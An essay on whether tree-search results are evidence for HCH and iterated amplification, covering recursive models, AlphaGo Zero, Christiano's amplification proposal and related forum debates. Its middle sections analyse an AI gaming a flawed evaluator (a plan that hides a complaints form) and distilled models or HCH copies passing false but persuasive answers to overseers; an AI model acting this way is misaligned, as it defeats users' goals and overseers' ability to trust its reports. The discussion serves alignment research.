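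Suppose the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n ≥ 0. One tactic starts a proof by induction, which leaves the subgoals of proving the claim for 0 and proving that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Another tactic splits the goal into one subgoal for even n and one for odd n. The two tactics are alternatives, and the subgoals each one leaves are parts.

If an automated prover's results are all independent, and it proves the claim for 0 in 99% of attempts and the induction step in 60%, induction succeeds 59% of the time. If it also proves the claim for even n in 80% of attempts and for odd n in 80%, splitting into those two cases succeeds 64% of the time. Trying both methods raises the chance of a proof to 85%.

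*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) describes this structure as two procedures that call each other. The prover receives a goal and makes up to k attempts, stopping as soon as one succeeds. The verifier checks each attempt. If an attempt leaves subgoals, the verifier sends each one to the prover and accepts the attempt only if the prover succeeds on all of them. Each call to the prover receives one goal and doesn't need the theorem it came from. Yang and colleagues use this to illustrate their general theory and don't test it.

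Unlike HCH, a proof assistant checks the proof of each subgoal and ensures that proving all the subgoals is enough to prove the original goal. A model that proposes a useless tactic wastes time but does not produce a false theorem. In HCH, when Hugh splits a comparison of two transit systems into questions about usefulness and cost, nothing guarantees that the answers will settle which system is better.

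Even formal subgoals can depend on each other. Suppose the theorem says that some number above 10 is both prime and one less than a multiple of 4. If a tactic leaves the choice of number open, one branch might prove that 13 is prime, while another proves that 15 is one less than a multiple of 4. Both proofs are correct, but they don't prove the theorem together, because the prover has to use the same number, such as 11, in both branches. Hugh had a similar problem with the Game of 24 when two copies could use the same 4.

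### Recursive calls that carry out a search

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proposes a language model that can call itself. When the model writes a call, the program pauses the current context and starts a new one containing only the subtask. When the subtask is finished, the program adds the answer to the paused context and discards the rest of the subtask's work. The model can make further calls while working on a subtask, so the contexts form a stack, with only the top one active.

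The central theorem is about the length of the active context. For an input of length n and a context limit S(n) that is at least n, it states:

TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞)

The left side contains every yes-or-no problem that an algorithm can solve in time exponential in S(n). The right side contains the problems that recursive models can solve when each context is proportional to S(n) but call depth and total text are unlimited. Without recursion, a model with the same context limit can solve only problems that take up to roughly S(n)² time.

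If the context can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, the results give three levels:

- **No recursive calls:** P, the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- **A fixed number of levels:** PSPACE. A model can also reach this by repeatedly summarising its work in a single context.
- **Unlimited levels:** EXP.

Yang and colleagues also prove that more elaborate programs around the model can't solve problems outside EXP under the same context limit, if the models and tools those programs use are not themselves too powerful.

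One of their proofs works much like the Turing machine construction for weak HCH. For a computation of T steps, each context needs only the input and about log T extra tokens to record its step and tape position. A single chain would need a context about as long as the computation.

By the theorem, every problem an algorithm can solve has a decomposition. This does not show that factored cognition works, because every context in the construction includes the whole input, while factored cognition requires people to work on small pieces without seeing the whole. As in the earlier complexity results, the decomposition also comes from an algorithm that already solves the problem. The construction reduces only context length. The calls may have to go exponentially deep, and repeating the same subtasks can make the total work even longer.

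The paper's first experiment uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true. Suppose Ann or Bob must come to a party, Cleo must come if Ann does, and Cleo must stay away if Ann comes. The model first tries the case where Ann comes. A recursive call returns "No" because Cleo would have to both come and stay away. The parent call then tries the case where Ann doesn't come, and another recursive call finds that all the conditions can be met if Bob comes.

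The parent call can answer "Yes" if either case returns "Yes", but it can answer "No", meaning the conditions are impossible to satisfy, only if both cases return "No". The two branches are therefore alternatives for a "Yes" and parts of the answer for a "No". Each call receives the original puzzle, the choices so far and the remaining conditions, so this is a tree search carried out through recursive calls. Isolating the calls doesn't by itself make it question decomposition.

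The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the steps of a standard satisfiability algorithm. They compared it with larger models that they hadn't trained for the task.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| Recursive model | 98% | 95% | 64% |

The training examples were all easy or medium, so the hard puzzles tested whether the model could extend the procedure. A score of 64% on 100 puzzles is better than guessing, but has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of recursion from that of special training, since none of the other models learned the algorithm's steps.

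The Go experiment separates these effects better. The task is to decide whether the player to move on a four-by-four board can force a win. As in the party puzzle's two cases, the possible moves are alternatives when the answer is "Win" and parts when it is "Lose". Each recursive call receives one board and returns only "Win" or "Lose".

Yang and colleagues trained three copies of a very small model on the same game analyses, using a different format for each copy. One wrote a single chain of thought, another could delete finished work from its context and keep summaries, and the third used recursive calls. The first two rows below give the percentage of positions for which each model reproduced the whole analysis.

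| Measure | Chain of thought | Summaries | Recursive calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Analyses like those in training | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Longer analyses than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Longest active context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

All three models gave the correct final answer on at least 96.5% of positions like those in training, so a test of answers alone would have hidden most of the difference. When the researchers also required every step to form a valid proof, the scores fell to 81.6% for the chain of thought, 90.6% for summaries and 96.9% for recursive calls.

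This is good evidence that a model can follow a long procedure more reliably when each call contains only the information needed for its step. The calls are isolated, and the parent combines their replies, as in HCH. But the rules of Go determine the subquestions, an exact solver provided the training examples, and a one-word reply gives the parent all the information it needs. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can find a useful way to split a question or convey a complicated answer to the parent.

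### Three questions for classifying a system

To sort these systems, we can ask:

1. If one branch fails, can another take its place?
2. Does a call see the original problem, or only its own piece?
3. Who chose how to divide the work?

The answer to the first question shows whether a system's branches are alternatives or parts of a problem, while the second and third show how closely a decomposition resembles HCH. Of the tested systems, ProbTree is closest to HCH, because a model chooses how to split the question and most calls receive only a piece of it. However, ProbTree's questions are factual and have known answers, so researchers can score its results against them, which they couldn't do for the questions HCH is meant to answer.

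| System | Alternatives | Parts | What a call sees | Who chose the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Graph of Thoughts (sorting)** | Repeated attempts at each job | Shorter lists | Its own list or the lists to merge; repair calls also see the full list | The user |
| **Tree of Problems** | None | Smaller problems of the same kind | Its own problem, or its children's problems and solutions | The researchers |
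| **RAP (mathematics) and VReST** | Different next subquestions | Subquestions along one path | The original problem and earlier results | The model, step by step |
| **DeepRAG (training search)** | Memory or retrieval for each subquestion | Subquestions along one path | The original question and earlier replies | The model, step by step |
| **ProbTree** | Two or three answers to each question | Subquestions in a tree | Its own question, with documents or its children's replies | The model, in advance |
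| **Formal theorem proving** | Tactics | Subgoals | The current goal | The model picks a tactic; the proof assistant works out the subgoals |
| **Recursive model (satisfiability)** | Cases, when looking for a "Yes" | Cases, when establishing a "No" | The original puzzle and the current case | A standard algorithm |
| **Recursive model (Go)** | Moves, when looking for a "Win" | Moves, when establishing a "Lose" | One board and replies about later boards | The rules of Go and an exact solver |

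## Two meanings of "amplification"

The best reason to connect tree search with HCH is that Christiano did so himself. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first posted in October 2017, he called DeepMind's new Go program a proof of concept for "a promising alignment strategy". AlphaGo Zero had learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of training it won all 100 games against an earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

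For any board position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network produces a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v). The program uses p and v to guide 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, then plays the move that the search favours, even if p ranks another move higher. Training then adjusts p to predict the search's choices, so the network learns to pick good moves without searching. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better training target.

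Christiano saw a general method in this. It starts with a weak policy, A, which is any system that chooses what to do in a given situation. Some procedure calls A many times to reach a better decision than a single call would give. Training then teaches A to make that better decision in one call, and the cycle repeats:

A₁ = Distill(Amplify(A₀)), A₂ = Distill(Amplify(A₁)), and so on.

In Go, A is the pair (p, v) and Amplify is tree search. For other tasks, he suggested that A could be a question-answering system and Amplify could break a question into pieces and have A answer each one. A could also be a policy that updates a set of working notes, and calling it repeatedly would let it "think longer".

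Capability amplification, in this broad sense, is any procedure that gets better decisions from a policy by calling it many times. HCH-style amplification is a particular case, where an overseer poses subquestions to copies of a model and combines their answers. Both fit the same training loop but use different procedures within it.

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification with questions |
|---|---|---|
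| **What the model learns to predict** | The move that search will choose, and the winner | The answer that a person with several copies of the model will give |
| **How amplification works** | It compares alternative moves | The person splits the question and combines the replies |
| **What defines success** | The rules of Go | The person's choices in splitting and combining |

Christiano described AlphaGo Zero's amplification scheme as tree search plus "a rollout to see who wins", but a reader correctly objected that the program doesn't use rollouts. Silver and Hassabis list this among its differences from earlier programs, which judged a position by playing fast, random games to the end. AlphaGo Zero uses its network's estimate instead. It does finish its training games, though, and uses the winners to correct v. The analogy therefore still holds, because the rules of Go determine what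 counts as success.

### Training without a scoreboard

In 2018, Christiano and his co-authors turned the idea into a training method and compared it with Expert Iteration, which Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber had proposed the year before. In Expert Iteration, a search algorithm acts as the expert and a network learns from its choices, much as in AlphaGo Zero. Christiano and his co-authors call their method "very similar". They also relate both methods to dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by reusing solutions to smaller ones. A Go program estimates the value of a position from the positions that follow it, and iterated amplification builds an answer from the answers to subquestions. In both cases, a neural network replaces the table in which a traditional algorithm stores its results.

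They say the key difference is that iterated amplification has no external objective. The search in Expert Iteration is directed at a goal its designers have already defined, such as winning a board game. In iterated amplification, the standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person chooses subquestions and combines the replies, which usually involves value judgements as well as facts. When comparing two transit systems, for example, the person has to decide how much a shorter journey is worth in higher fares. The model therefore has to learn this standard while it learns to answer questions.

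Working without an external objective also removes a check on errors. A Go network that misjudges which positions are strong loses games, but if a person habitually underestimates maintenance costs, every round of training can reproduce the error without a final score to reveal it.

Commenters discussed this point after Christiano reposted the article in January 2019. Charlie Steiner initially took the "tree" in iterated amplification to be a search over outputs. He argued that tree search works as amplification in Go because the program can evaluate future positions and somebody eventually wins, which keeps p tied to reality. A model that predicts a person consulting the same model seemed to him to have no such tie. He pictured the system producing many outputs in the hope that one was a fixed point, meaning an output that stays the same when the process runs again.

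Christiano agreed that there was "a real sense" in which AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. He said this concern was part of the motivation for the experiments in the 2018 paper. Steiner then realised that the tree was meant to be task decomposition, and said this made the analogy "a lot tighter". He added a note to his first comment saying he hadn't understood the topic.

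His misunderstanding shows how easily the Go example can lead a reader to imagine the wrong kind of tree, especially since Christiano's article moves from one kind to the other in a few sentences. But Steiner's point about grounding doesn't depend on the misunderstanding. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked whether A is also grounded, because at some point a person answers without any A to consult. Steiner agreed that this holds when training data is collected, but still saw a difference during amplification itself. Even if both players in a simulated Go game move at random, one of them wins and the program learns something true about Go, whereas a tree of poor answers rests only on what a person believes about its smallest questions.

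### Why stronger search can make alignment worse

Christiano hoped to avoid specifying a reward function. The training loop converges towards a policy that another round would not change. If every round made the policy more capable while keeping it aligned (trying to do what its users want), the result would be a powerful and aligned system. The amplification step therefore has to increase the policy's capability and preserve its alignment.

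He called tree search an amplification scheme, but in the same article he rejected it for the purpose HCH was meant to serve, because he thought it failed the alignment requirement. He wrote that using it to achieve a simple goal in the real world "wouldn't preserve alignment". He thought that letting a policy think longer might preserve it, as long as the policy was close enough to aligned at the start.

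When Gurkenglas asked how Christiano knew this, another commenter, Ofer, explained that tree search maximises whatever function the designer gives it. If that function is an imperfect version of what people want, maximising it hard enough leads away from what they want.

Suppose a company wants a system to reduce customer complaints, and an evaluator gives higher scores to plans that it predicts will lead to fewer complaints. Most high-scoring plans fix a fault in the product, but one plan in a thousand hides the complaints form so well that almost nobody finds it, and this plan scores highest. If a search considers ten independently generated plans, the chance that at least one is of this kind is 1%. With a thousand plans the chance is 63%, and with ten thousand it is over 99.9%. The evaluator is the same each time, but the widest search almost always returns a plan that the evaluator wrongly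 scored highest.

A search with a weak evaluator may return a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Here, it returns a plan that works very well for a purpose the company doesn't have, and a more capable search is better at finding such plans.

Imitative HCH has no step that ranks answers by a score. If Hugh would suggest hiding the form one time in a thousand, a machine that imitates him perfectly makes that suggestion equally often, however much computing power is available. Adding copies lets Hugh investigate more questions about the product, but it doesn't select for answers that score well. This is the main argument that HCH-style amplification could preserve alignment when tree search doesn't. The argument assumes that Hugh himself wants the right thing.

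### Mennen's defence of search

In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, Alex Mennen (2018) argues that tree search can improve alignment as well as capability. He separates the two properties because people usually judge a Go program only by how often it wins. A program that tries to win but plays badly is aligned but not very capable. One way to build a capable but misaligned program is to give a tree search a network that rates board positions more or less arbitrarily. This program would be very good at steering the game towards highly rated positions, whether or not they helped it win.

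AlphaGo Zero could do this to some extent whenever its network overrates a bad position, because the search will look for ways to reach it. But the search also examines the moves that follow, so if v gives a position a 90% chance of winning and the search finds a strong reply that leaves the player with 20%, the program can correct its estimate. Mennen concludes that search makes the program stronger and more directed toward winning. Training loses some of both gains because the network imitates the search imperfectly. AlphaGo Zero improved overall, so the gains from search must have been larger than the losses from training.

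This is a good account of Go, but whether it applies elsewhere depends on the kind of mistake. Winning is clearly the right objective in Go, but AlphaGo Zero's network can be wrong about who will win. Looking further ahead helps because later positions are closer to the end of the game. In the complaints example, looking further ahead would give a more accurate forecast of complaints, but the plan to hide the form would still rank first because its forecast is correct. Search can correct a poor estimate of an objective, but it can't correct the company's choice of the wrong objective, so Mennen's argument is compatible with Christiano's verdict on real-world goals.

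Mennen doesn't rely on search when he applies his argument to iterated amplification. He expects each amplification step to increase capability through extra computing power and to increase alignment because a human overseer takes part. Distillation will reduce both. He thinks this loss may be impossible to prevent entirely, so distillation mainly needs to avoid introducing problems that the next round of amplification can't fix. For instance, an overseer who notices that two cost estimates disagree can ask about them again. But if a distilled model has learned to give false answers that overseers find convincing, the next round will probably keep those answers.

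Ofer considered making distillation safe the hardest part of the approach, and doubted that a system trained this way could compete with one built without safety restrictions. In 2019 he guessed that there was only a 10% chance that an aligned system would take at most five times as long to build as an unrestricted one, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. He assumed that distillation would use only supervised learning and whatever was needed to make it safe. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, when he gave a probability "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train state-of-the-art agents that were benign. These figures are personal judgements, and neither man had such a system to measure.

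### Selection inside HCH

The contrast between search and HCH weakens when the model learns from ratings, as in max-HCH, because an answer can score well by misleading the person. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their 2018 experiments, but they suspected that in many important applications developers would instead learn a reward function from the person and the copies working together, then train the model to maximise it. So the version that developers are most likely to use may be open to the same objection as tree search.

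It would at least have a better evaluator. A person rating the complaints plan could ask one copy what the plan changes on the website and another whether customers could still find the form. A fixed formula that counts complaints could not check either. But the model that writes the plans also improves with each round, and the method works only if the person and the copies can keep finding the tricks in its plans. That depends on how well people can decompose the task of checking a plan.

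John Wentworth argues that selection can arise even in the imitative version. A copy far down the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument that makes the message hard to ignore. If the copy above finds the argument persuasive, it passes the message up. Messages that copies tend to pass on will travel further, whether or not they are true. In a huge tree, even a rare kind of message will appear many times, and copies will often have to choose which of several to repeat. The one that reaches the top could be extremely persuasive, even though every copy was trying to help.

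The effect could be strong. In a tree with ten levels, nine people, including Hugh, have to repeat a message from the bottom for it to reach the final answer. The chance of that is one in a billion if each repeats it with a probability of 10%, but 39% if the probability is 90%. With ten questions per person, the bottom level has a billion copies, so a message that people repeat 90% of the time could matter even if only one copy in a billion thought of it.

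Imitative HCH therefore doesn't select answers by score, but selection can still happen. Unlike a search, HCH has no part that deliberately produces thousands of variations on a message and keeps the one that works best on Hugh. The copies can also adopt a rule of discarding anything that doesn't answer the question they asked, which would stop the crudest messages but not a false answer to the right question. Because iterated amplification trains the model on whatever the person finally writes, a persuasive error that survives one round may appear more often in the next.

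One possible remedy is to let the copies run experiments, which would give HCH some of the grounding that Christiano acknowledged it lacked. A claim that failed a test would then have trouble spreading, however convincing it sounded. This would help most with factual questions that are quick to test, and much less with forecasts about an economy or judgements about what a city should value.

### "Iterated distillation and amplification" since 2025

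Recent writers often use "amplification" for any extra computation that improves a model's answers. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord uses "iterated distillation and amplification" for the same training loop. His amplification step is any boost from extra inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. He credits Christiano with independently discovering the idea in the context of AI safety, but his main example is AlphaGo Zero.

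Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version of the essay, calculates that AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 rounds of amplification and distillation in 40 days. This brought its network to a rating of 3,055 without any search, about the level of a human professional. Tree search raised the rating to 5,185, so it still added a great deal that distillation had not taught the network. By the usual formula for such ratings, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

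Ord suggests doing the same with language models. A developer would take a model such as GPT-4o, have it reason at length before answering, and train a new model to give the resulting answers directly. The developer would then repeat the process with the new model. Ord stresses that this might not work, because progress could stop after a few rounds or each round could need a larger model. In the October 2025 revision, he adds that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the method successfully for language models, which "should give pause". DeepSeek's failed attempt to improve its models through repeated rounds of tree search fits this assessment.

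Ord's definition is a fair reading of Christiano, since the 2017 article gives thinking longer as an example of amplification. Ord leaves out the requirement that amplification preserve alignment, but he doesn't need it because he is writing about how fast capabilities could grow. He presents the loop mainly as a challenge for governance, because it could lead to recursive self-improvement inside a company while outsiders know little about its best models.

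*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, takes Ord's usage further. In its March 2027, a fictional company makes a breakthrough with iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification here can mean letting a model think longer, running many copies in parallel, or both, followed by an intensive effort to evaluate the results and keep only the best. Selecting the best results makes it a search in the sense that matters for alignment. Amplification can also include consulting other AIs, which could involve asking them subquestions, but the definition doesn't require that.

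*AI 2027* acknowledges that the method depends on the evaluator. Early versions worked on mathematics and programming because a program could check the answers. The method spreads to many other tasks once models have become "sufficiently good at verifying more subjective things". *AI 2027* assumes that models learn to make these judgments, whereas HCH was supposed to explain how a person could make them by splitting up the question. The scenario also links to the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues to support its claim that self-improvement for general intelligence had already had minor successes. That paper tested small models on five algorithmic tasks, which a hand-written program divided into subquestions, so it is weak support for a claim about general intelligence.

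Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company, has applied the name to models it trained. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) calls iterated distillation and amplification an "alignment strategy" for superintelligence. Its examples of amplification are chains of thought, answer verification and sampling several responses. None of these involves a person who splits questions and combines the replies, and the company says one advantage is that an overseer's intelligence doesn't limit the result. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) names AlphaGo's tree search as the pattern to follow. It reports that the largest new model matched a recent version of DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning chains 60% shorter, which suggests that training had built some of the reasoning into the model.

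Deep Cogito's evidence consists of benchmark scores and costs, which can show that a model has become more capable or efficient, but not whether amplification kept it aligned. Training that made a model better at impressing a flawed evaluator could produce similar gains. Deep Cogito calls its approach an "alignment strategy", but it omits the part of Christiano's method that was meant to achieve alignment.

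Some uses in 2026 are looser still. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline for a model that operates software tools. A larger DeepSeek model supplies five million examples of carrying out tasks, and for each correct command the developers add three faulty ones, such as a flight booking with a date in the past. The smaller model also learns to correct failed attempts using a teacher's criticism. Much of the improvement therefore comes from a stronger model, whereas AlphaGo Zero and iterated amplification were meant to get better decisions out of the model they already had. The "amplification" in the title of *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) refers to improving weak models when they answer, which doesn't imply a later round of training.

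## What search results can and cannot show about HCH

When one word covers both tree search and HCH, it is easy to argue from one to the other:

1. Tree search gets better answers from a model than a single call does.
2. Tree search is amplification.
3. HCH is amplification.
4. Therefore, HCH would get better answers than a single call does.

Premise 1 is often true. For example, GPT-4's success rate in the Game of 24 rose from 4% to 74%. But the word "amplification" causes a problem however we read it.

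Premise 2 is false in the narrow, HCH-style sense, because Tree of Thoughts poses no subquestions. In the broad sense, premise 2 is true whenever a search succeeds, but premise 3 already assumes the conclusion that HCH gives better answers than a single call.

A neutral definition would include any procedure that calls a model many times, whether or not it works. Both premises are true under that definition, but the conclusion follows only if every such procedure works. That isn't the case, because tree search with a poor evaluator can do worse than a single answer.

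A weaker argument still holds. Search and HCH both rely on many calls to a model, so success with one might make success with the other more likely. How much more likely depends on what HCH needs to work and whether a search result tests any of those requirements.

### Who has argued this way

The four steps above are a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published the argument about Tree of Thoughts in this form. Christiano does not seem to be its source, although he called AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he treats an amplification step that preserves alignment as something researchers still have to design, and he suggests testing candidates by putting them in place of tree search in AlphaGo Zero's architecture. He would hardly need those tests if the Go results had settled the matter.

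Michaël Trazzi came closer in April 2023, when he asked on the forum LessWrong, *Should AutoGPT update us towards researching IDA?* IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, and AutoGPT was a program that chained many GPT-4 calls and gave the model memory and internet access. Trazzi asked whether rapid progress with such programs made IDA a better candidate for aligning powerful AI.

David Reber answered that AutoGPT looked like "evidence for capabilities, not evidence for the ease of scalable oversight". Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge directly. He thought that anyone who saw the main obstacle to IDA as whether recursive improvement is easy should change their mind somewhat, but that everyone else's opinion should stay about the same.

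Trazzi replied that researchers now had more ways to test IDA, and that future systems seemed likely to delegate tasks to sub-agents. These are good reasons to study IDA, but they don't make it more likely to work. Charlie Steiner agreed that language models suited such methods, but still thought IDA was too prone to training a model to "hack itself". He also worried that people arranged in the same way would do this too, and no benchmark score for AutoGPT could have settled that worry.

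Reber also described an experiment in which researchers would run IDA with AutoGPT and check whether some measure of alignment at least held steady while capabilities improved. He was sceptical of his own idea, partly because he knew of no well-rounded measure of alignment.

Reber's objection applies more strongly to Tree of Thoughts than to AutoGPT, because AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 to break tasks down and Tree of Thoughts doesn't prompt a model to do this.

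### What HCH needs

Leaving alignment aside, HCH needs several things to be true before it can give good answers to hard questions:

1. Hard questions have parts that somebody can answer without seeing the whole.
2. The person splitting the question can find those parts.
3. The answers combine without errors that ruin the result.
4. All of this holds for questions whose final answers nobody can check.
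5. A model can learn to give the combined answers directly without losing most of the improvement.

Ideal HCH needs only the first four requirements. The fifth matters for iterated amplification. For each requirement, we can ask whether tree search would still help if that requirement were not met.

Tree of Thoughts would work exactly as well as it does now even if hard questions had no self-contained parts, so that understanding any piece took an understanding of the whole. This is because each call in the Game of 24 receives all the remaining numbers and has to reach 24. Christiano and colleagues ran experiments in which a hand-written program did split the questions, yet they say even these "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". Tree of Thoughts doesn't split questions at all, so its results can hardly shed more light on this.

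If good splits exist but people can't find them, search would again do well, because the programmer decides in advance what counts as a step and the model only has to suggest some. Suggesting a useful next step is somewhat like suggesting a useful subquestion, but a search can drop a bad equation after evaluating it once, whereas Hugh may not discover that he split a question badly until he has all the answers.

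Errors also affect the two methods differently. One of the tasks that Christiano and colleagues used is like tracking a card through repeated identical shuffles. To find where 40 shuffles take the card, the program uses the model to find where 20 take it, then where 20 more take it from there. Each answer relies on several correct answers from the level below, so the combined system of program and model was slightly less accurate at each level than the model had been one level down. The model then lost a little more accuracy as it learned to imitate the combined system. These losses were small, but they might be larger with messier questions and more levels. Even if they made the top answer worthless, a search over three equations would work just as well as before, because a wrong branch doesn't affect the others.

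The two methods differ most in their need for a way to check answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that if they had an external measure of quality, they wouldn't need a person to propose decompositions, because an AI could search for whatever scored best. Decomposition is therefore meant for cases where search has no reliable measure of quality to optimize. Ord observes in his Forethought essay that extra computation at answer time helps most when the solution is objectively verifiable, so the largest search gains come from tasks that don't need HCH. The creative-writing test in Tree of Thoughts is an exception because it had no answer key, but simple revision did as well as search on that test.

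### Search results that involve training

Ordinary tree search doesn't train the model, so it can't show whether a model would keep what it gained from amplification. Experiments that do train a model on the results of many calls deserve more weight.

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, began with neural networks that learned board games by playing against themselves. At each position the researchers selected, a network ran 50 steps of Monte Carlo tree search and recorded its preferred move, the alternatives and how play might continue. A program replayed each record under the rules of the game and threw out any it couldn't reproduce. It turned the rest into written explanations of why one move was better than another and simple questions about the board, such as which moves were legal.

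The language model Qwen3-4B-Base then learned from this material. Its win rate on games left out of the training rose from 15% to 45%. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 24.1 to 36.6, even though the training contained no mathematics problems. The size of the improvement varied across models.

Superficial habits learned from search in board games shouldn't improve a model's mathematics, so the result is some evidence that distillation can teach more than such habits. But the training data was checked against the rules of each game, and a player separate from the language model did the searching. Molfetta and colleagues chose a separate player because a model that generates its own training data passes on its current errors. Iterated amplification can't avoid this problem, since copies of the learner answer the subquestions.

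*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, an anonymous paper from 2022, did train a model on its own reasoning. The model, which had 540 billion parameters, wrote several chains of thought for each question, and the program kept those that reached a high-confidence answer by majority vote. After the model trained on these chains, without being given any correct answers, its score on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%.

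Commenters on LessWrong connected this paper with IDA, and one saw it as a chance for sceptics to look for failures. The connection is reasonable because many calls gave a better answer than one, the model learned to produce that answer in a single call, and the training used no external objective. The paper is better evidence for IDA than the Game of 24 result is.

But the calls were all attempts at the same question, and voting helps only when right answers are already fairly common. One commenter suggested that the training simply made an inconsistent model more consistent. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* proposes a similar theory, called sharpening. Self-training can't create information the model lacks, but it can make the model more likely to produce answers it can already recognise as good. HCH is supposed to do more, by assembling answers that no single call would be likely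 to give.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how weak the evidence is. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.40 that decomposition works as HCH needs it to. They expect tree search to beat a single call with a probability of 0.90 if decomposition works and 0.85 if it doesn't. All these numbers are illustrative. After a successful search, their new probability is:

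(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.85) = 0.36 / 0.87 = 0.41

The result barely changes their estimate because the likelihood ratio, 0.90/0.85, is only 1.06. Suppose they then run a test in which isolated copies have to answer real subquestions, and they expect a good result with a probability of 0.60 if decomposition works and 0.15 if it doesn't. The ratio is 4, so a good result raises their estimate from 0.40 to 0.73. Even if decomposition works, this test is less likely to succeed than the search, but it is more informative because success would be unlikely if decomposition didn't work.

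A 70-point gain from search in the Game of 24 is stronger evidence about HCH than a 5-point gain only if large gains are more likely when decomposition works. That seems doubtful, since the size of the gain depends mostly on how often the model happens to produce a solution and how easily the program can recognise it.

Collecting more search papers doesn't help much either, because their results aren't independent. Once we know that search works on one arithmetic puzzle, we expect it to work on the next, whatever we believe about HCH. Ten results with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 each would raise a probability of 0.40 to 0.54 if they were independent, so the actual increase would be smaller.

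A reader may well disagree with 0.85. The best reason to choose a lower number is that search and HCH share some ingredients.

### What carries over from search

The most obvious similarity between tree search and HCH is that many calls can beat one. Christiano and colleagues base iterated amplification on a modest assumption close to this. Hugh meets that assumption if he gives ten copies the same puzzle and uses a calculator to find a correct answer.

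So HCH gets the gains of search wherever Hugh can run the search himself. *A guide to Iterated Amplification and Debate* gives the extreme example of an HCH tree that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation. The conclusion of the original argument is therefore true for chess and the Game of 24. But no rule determines whether an economic policy is wise. The chess example also depends on an ideal tree, and the guide says that a model trained by IDA could not do the same.

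Probably no one doubts HCH because they think extra calls are always useless, so evidence that extra calls can help adds very little on its own.

Judgement is a more serious candidate, because a search works only if something can tell promising partial work from unpromising work, and Hugh needs the same ability when he decides which replies to trust. According to *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, models are often better at verifying the quality of a response than at generating a correct one, which is evidence that they have this ability. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2025) calls this the generation-verification gap, and finds that one version of it grows steadily with the computation spent on pretraining. If that trend continues, both search programs and overseers should benefit.

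Judging in a search still differs from judging in HCH, because a search only has to rank its candidates. If an evaluator overrates every plan by 20%, the best plan still comes first. But when a copy sends Hugh a forecast of passenger numbers that is 20% too high, he has no other forecast to compare it with, and the error goes into his answer if he accepts it. He could ask for several forecasts, but they might all be too high. Hugh also has to judge answers to questions for which researchers have no answer key, so they can't measure how well he judges them.

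Even so, both HCH and search are more likely to succeed if models judge partial work well. Someone persuaded by this might lower 0.85 to 0.75. A successful search would then raise 0.40 to 0.44 instead of 0.41.

Finally, choosing a decomposition may itself require a search. One of the tasks from 2018 was to find the shortest route through a network. To choose the first step, the hand-written program compares the model's suggestion with another candidate, sometimes just a random neighbouring point, and uses the model's distance estimates to keep the closer one. This is a small search inside a decomposition, and Hugh might need much larger ones to divide up an unfamiliar problem.

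Search is useful to HCH, but that doesn't make existing search results informative about HCH. To use search, Hugh would have to compare ways of splitting a question and predict which would lead to a good answer before he had the replies. The Game of 24 program compares equations. RAP is closer because it compares subquestions, but each of its calls includes the original problem. The usefulness of search adds almost nothing to the evidence about HCH until somebody runs a search that compares ways of splitting a question and sends each part to an isolated copy.

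### What failed searches show

It is also a mistake to treat the failure of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) as evidence against HCH, which doesn't depend on it. DeepSeek's team gave up on MCTS while developing R1, and *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* takes the model's success to suggest that reasoning may need only guessing and checking, with "no need for MCTS". That may be right about mathematics, but guessing and checking requires a way to check answers, and HCH has to work without one.

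More recent failures have causes even more specific to search. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared two search methods on mathematics problems, using Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and giving each method between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens per problem.

The first method, DPTS, is based on Monte Carlo tree search and needs many attempts before its estimates become reliable. With 3,000 tokens and the larger model, it failed to finish a single answer on 74% of Math500 benchmark problems. With 10,000 tokens, that fell to about 31%.

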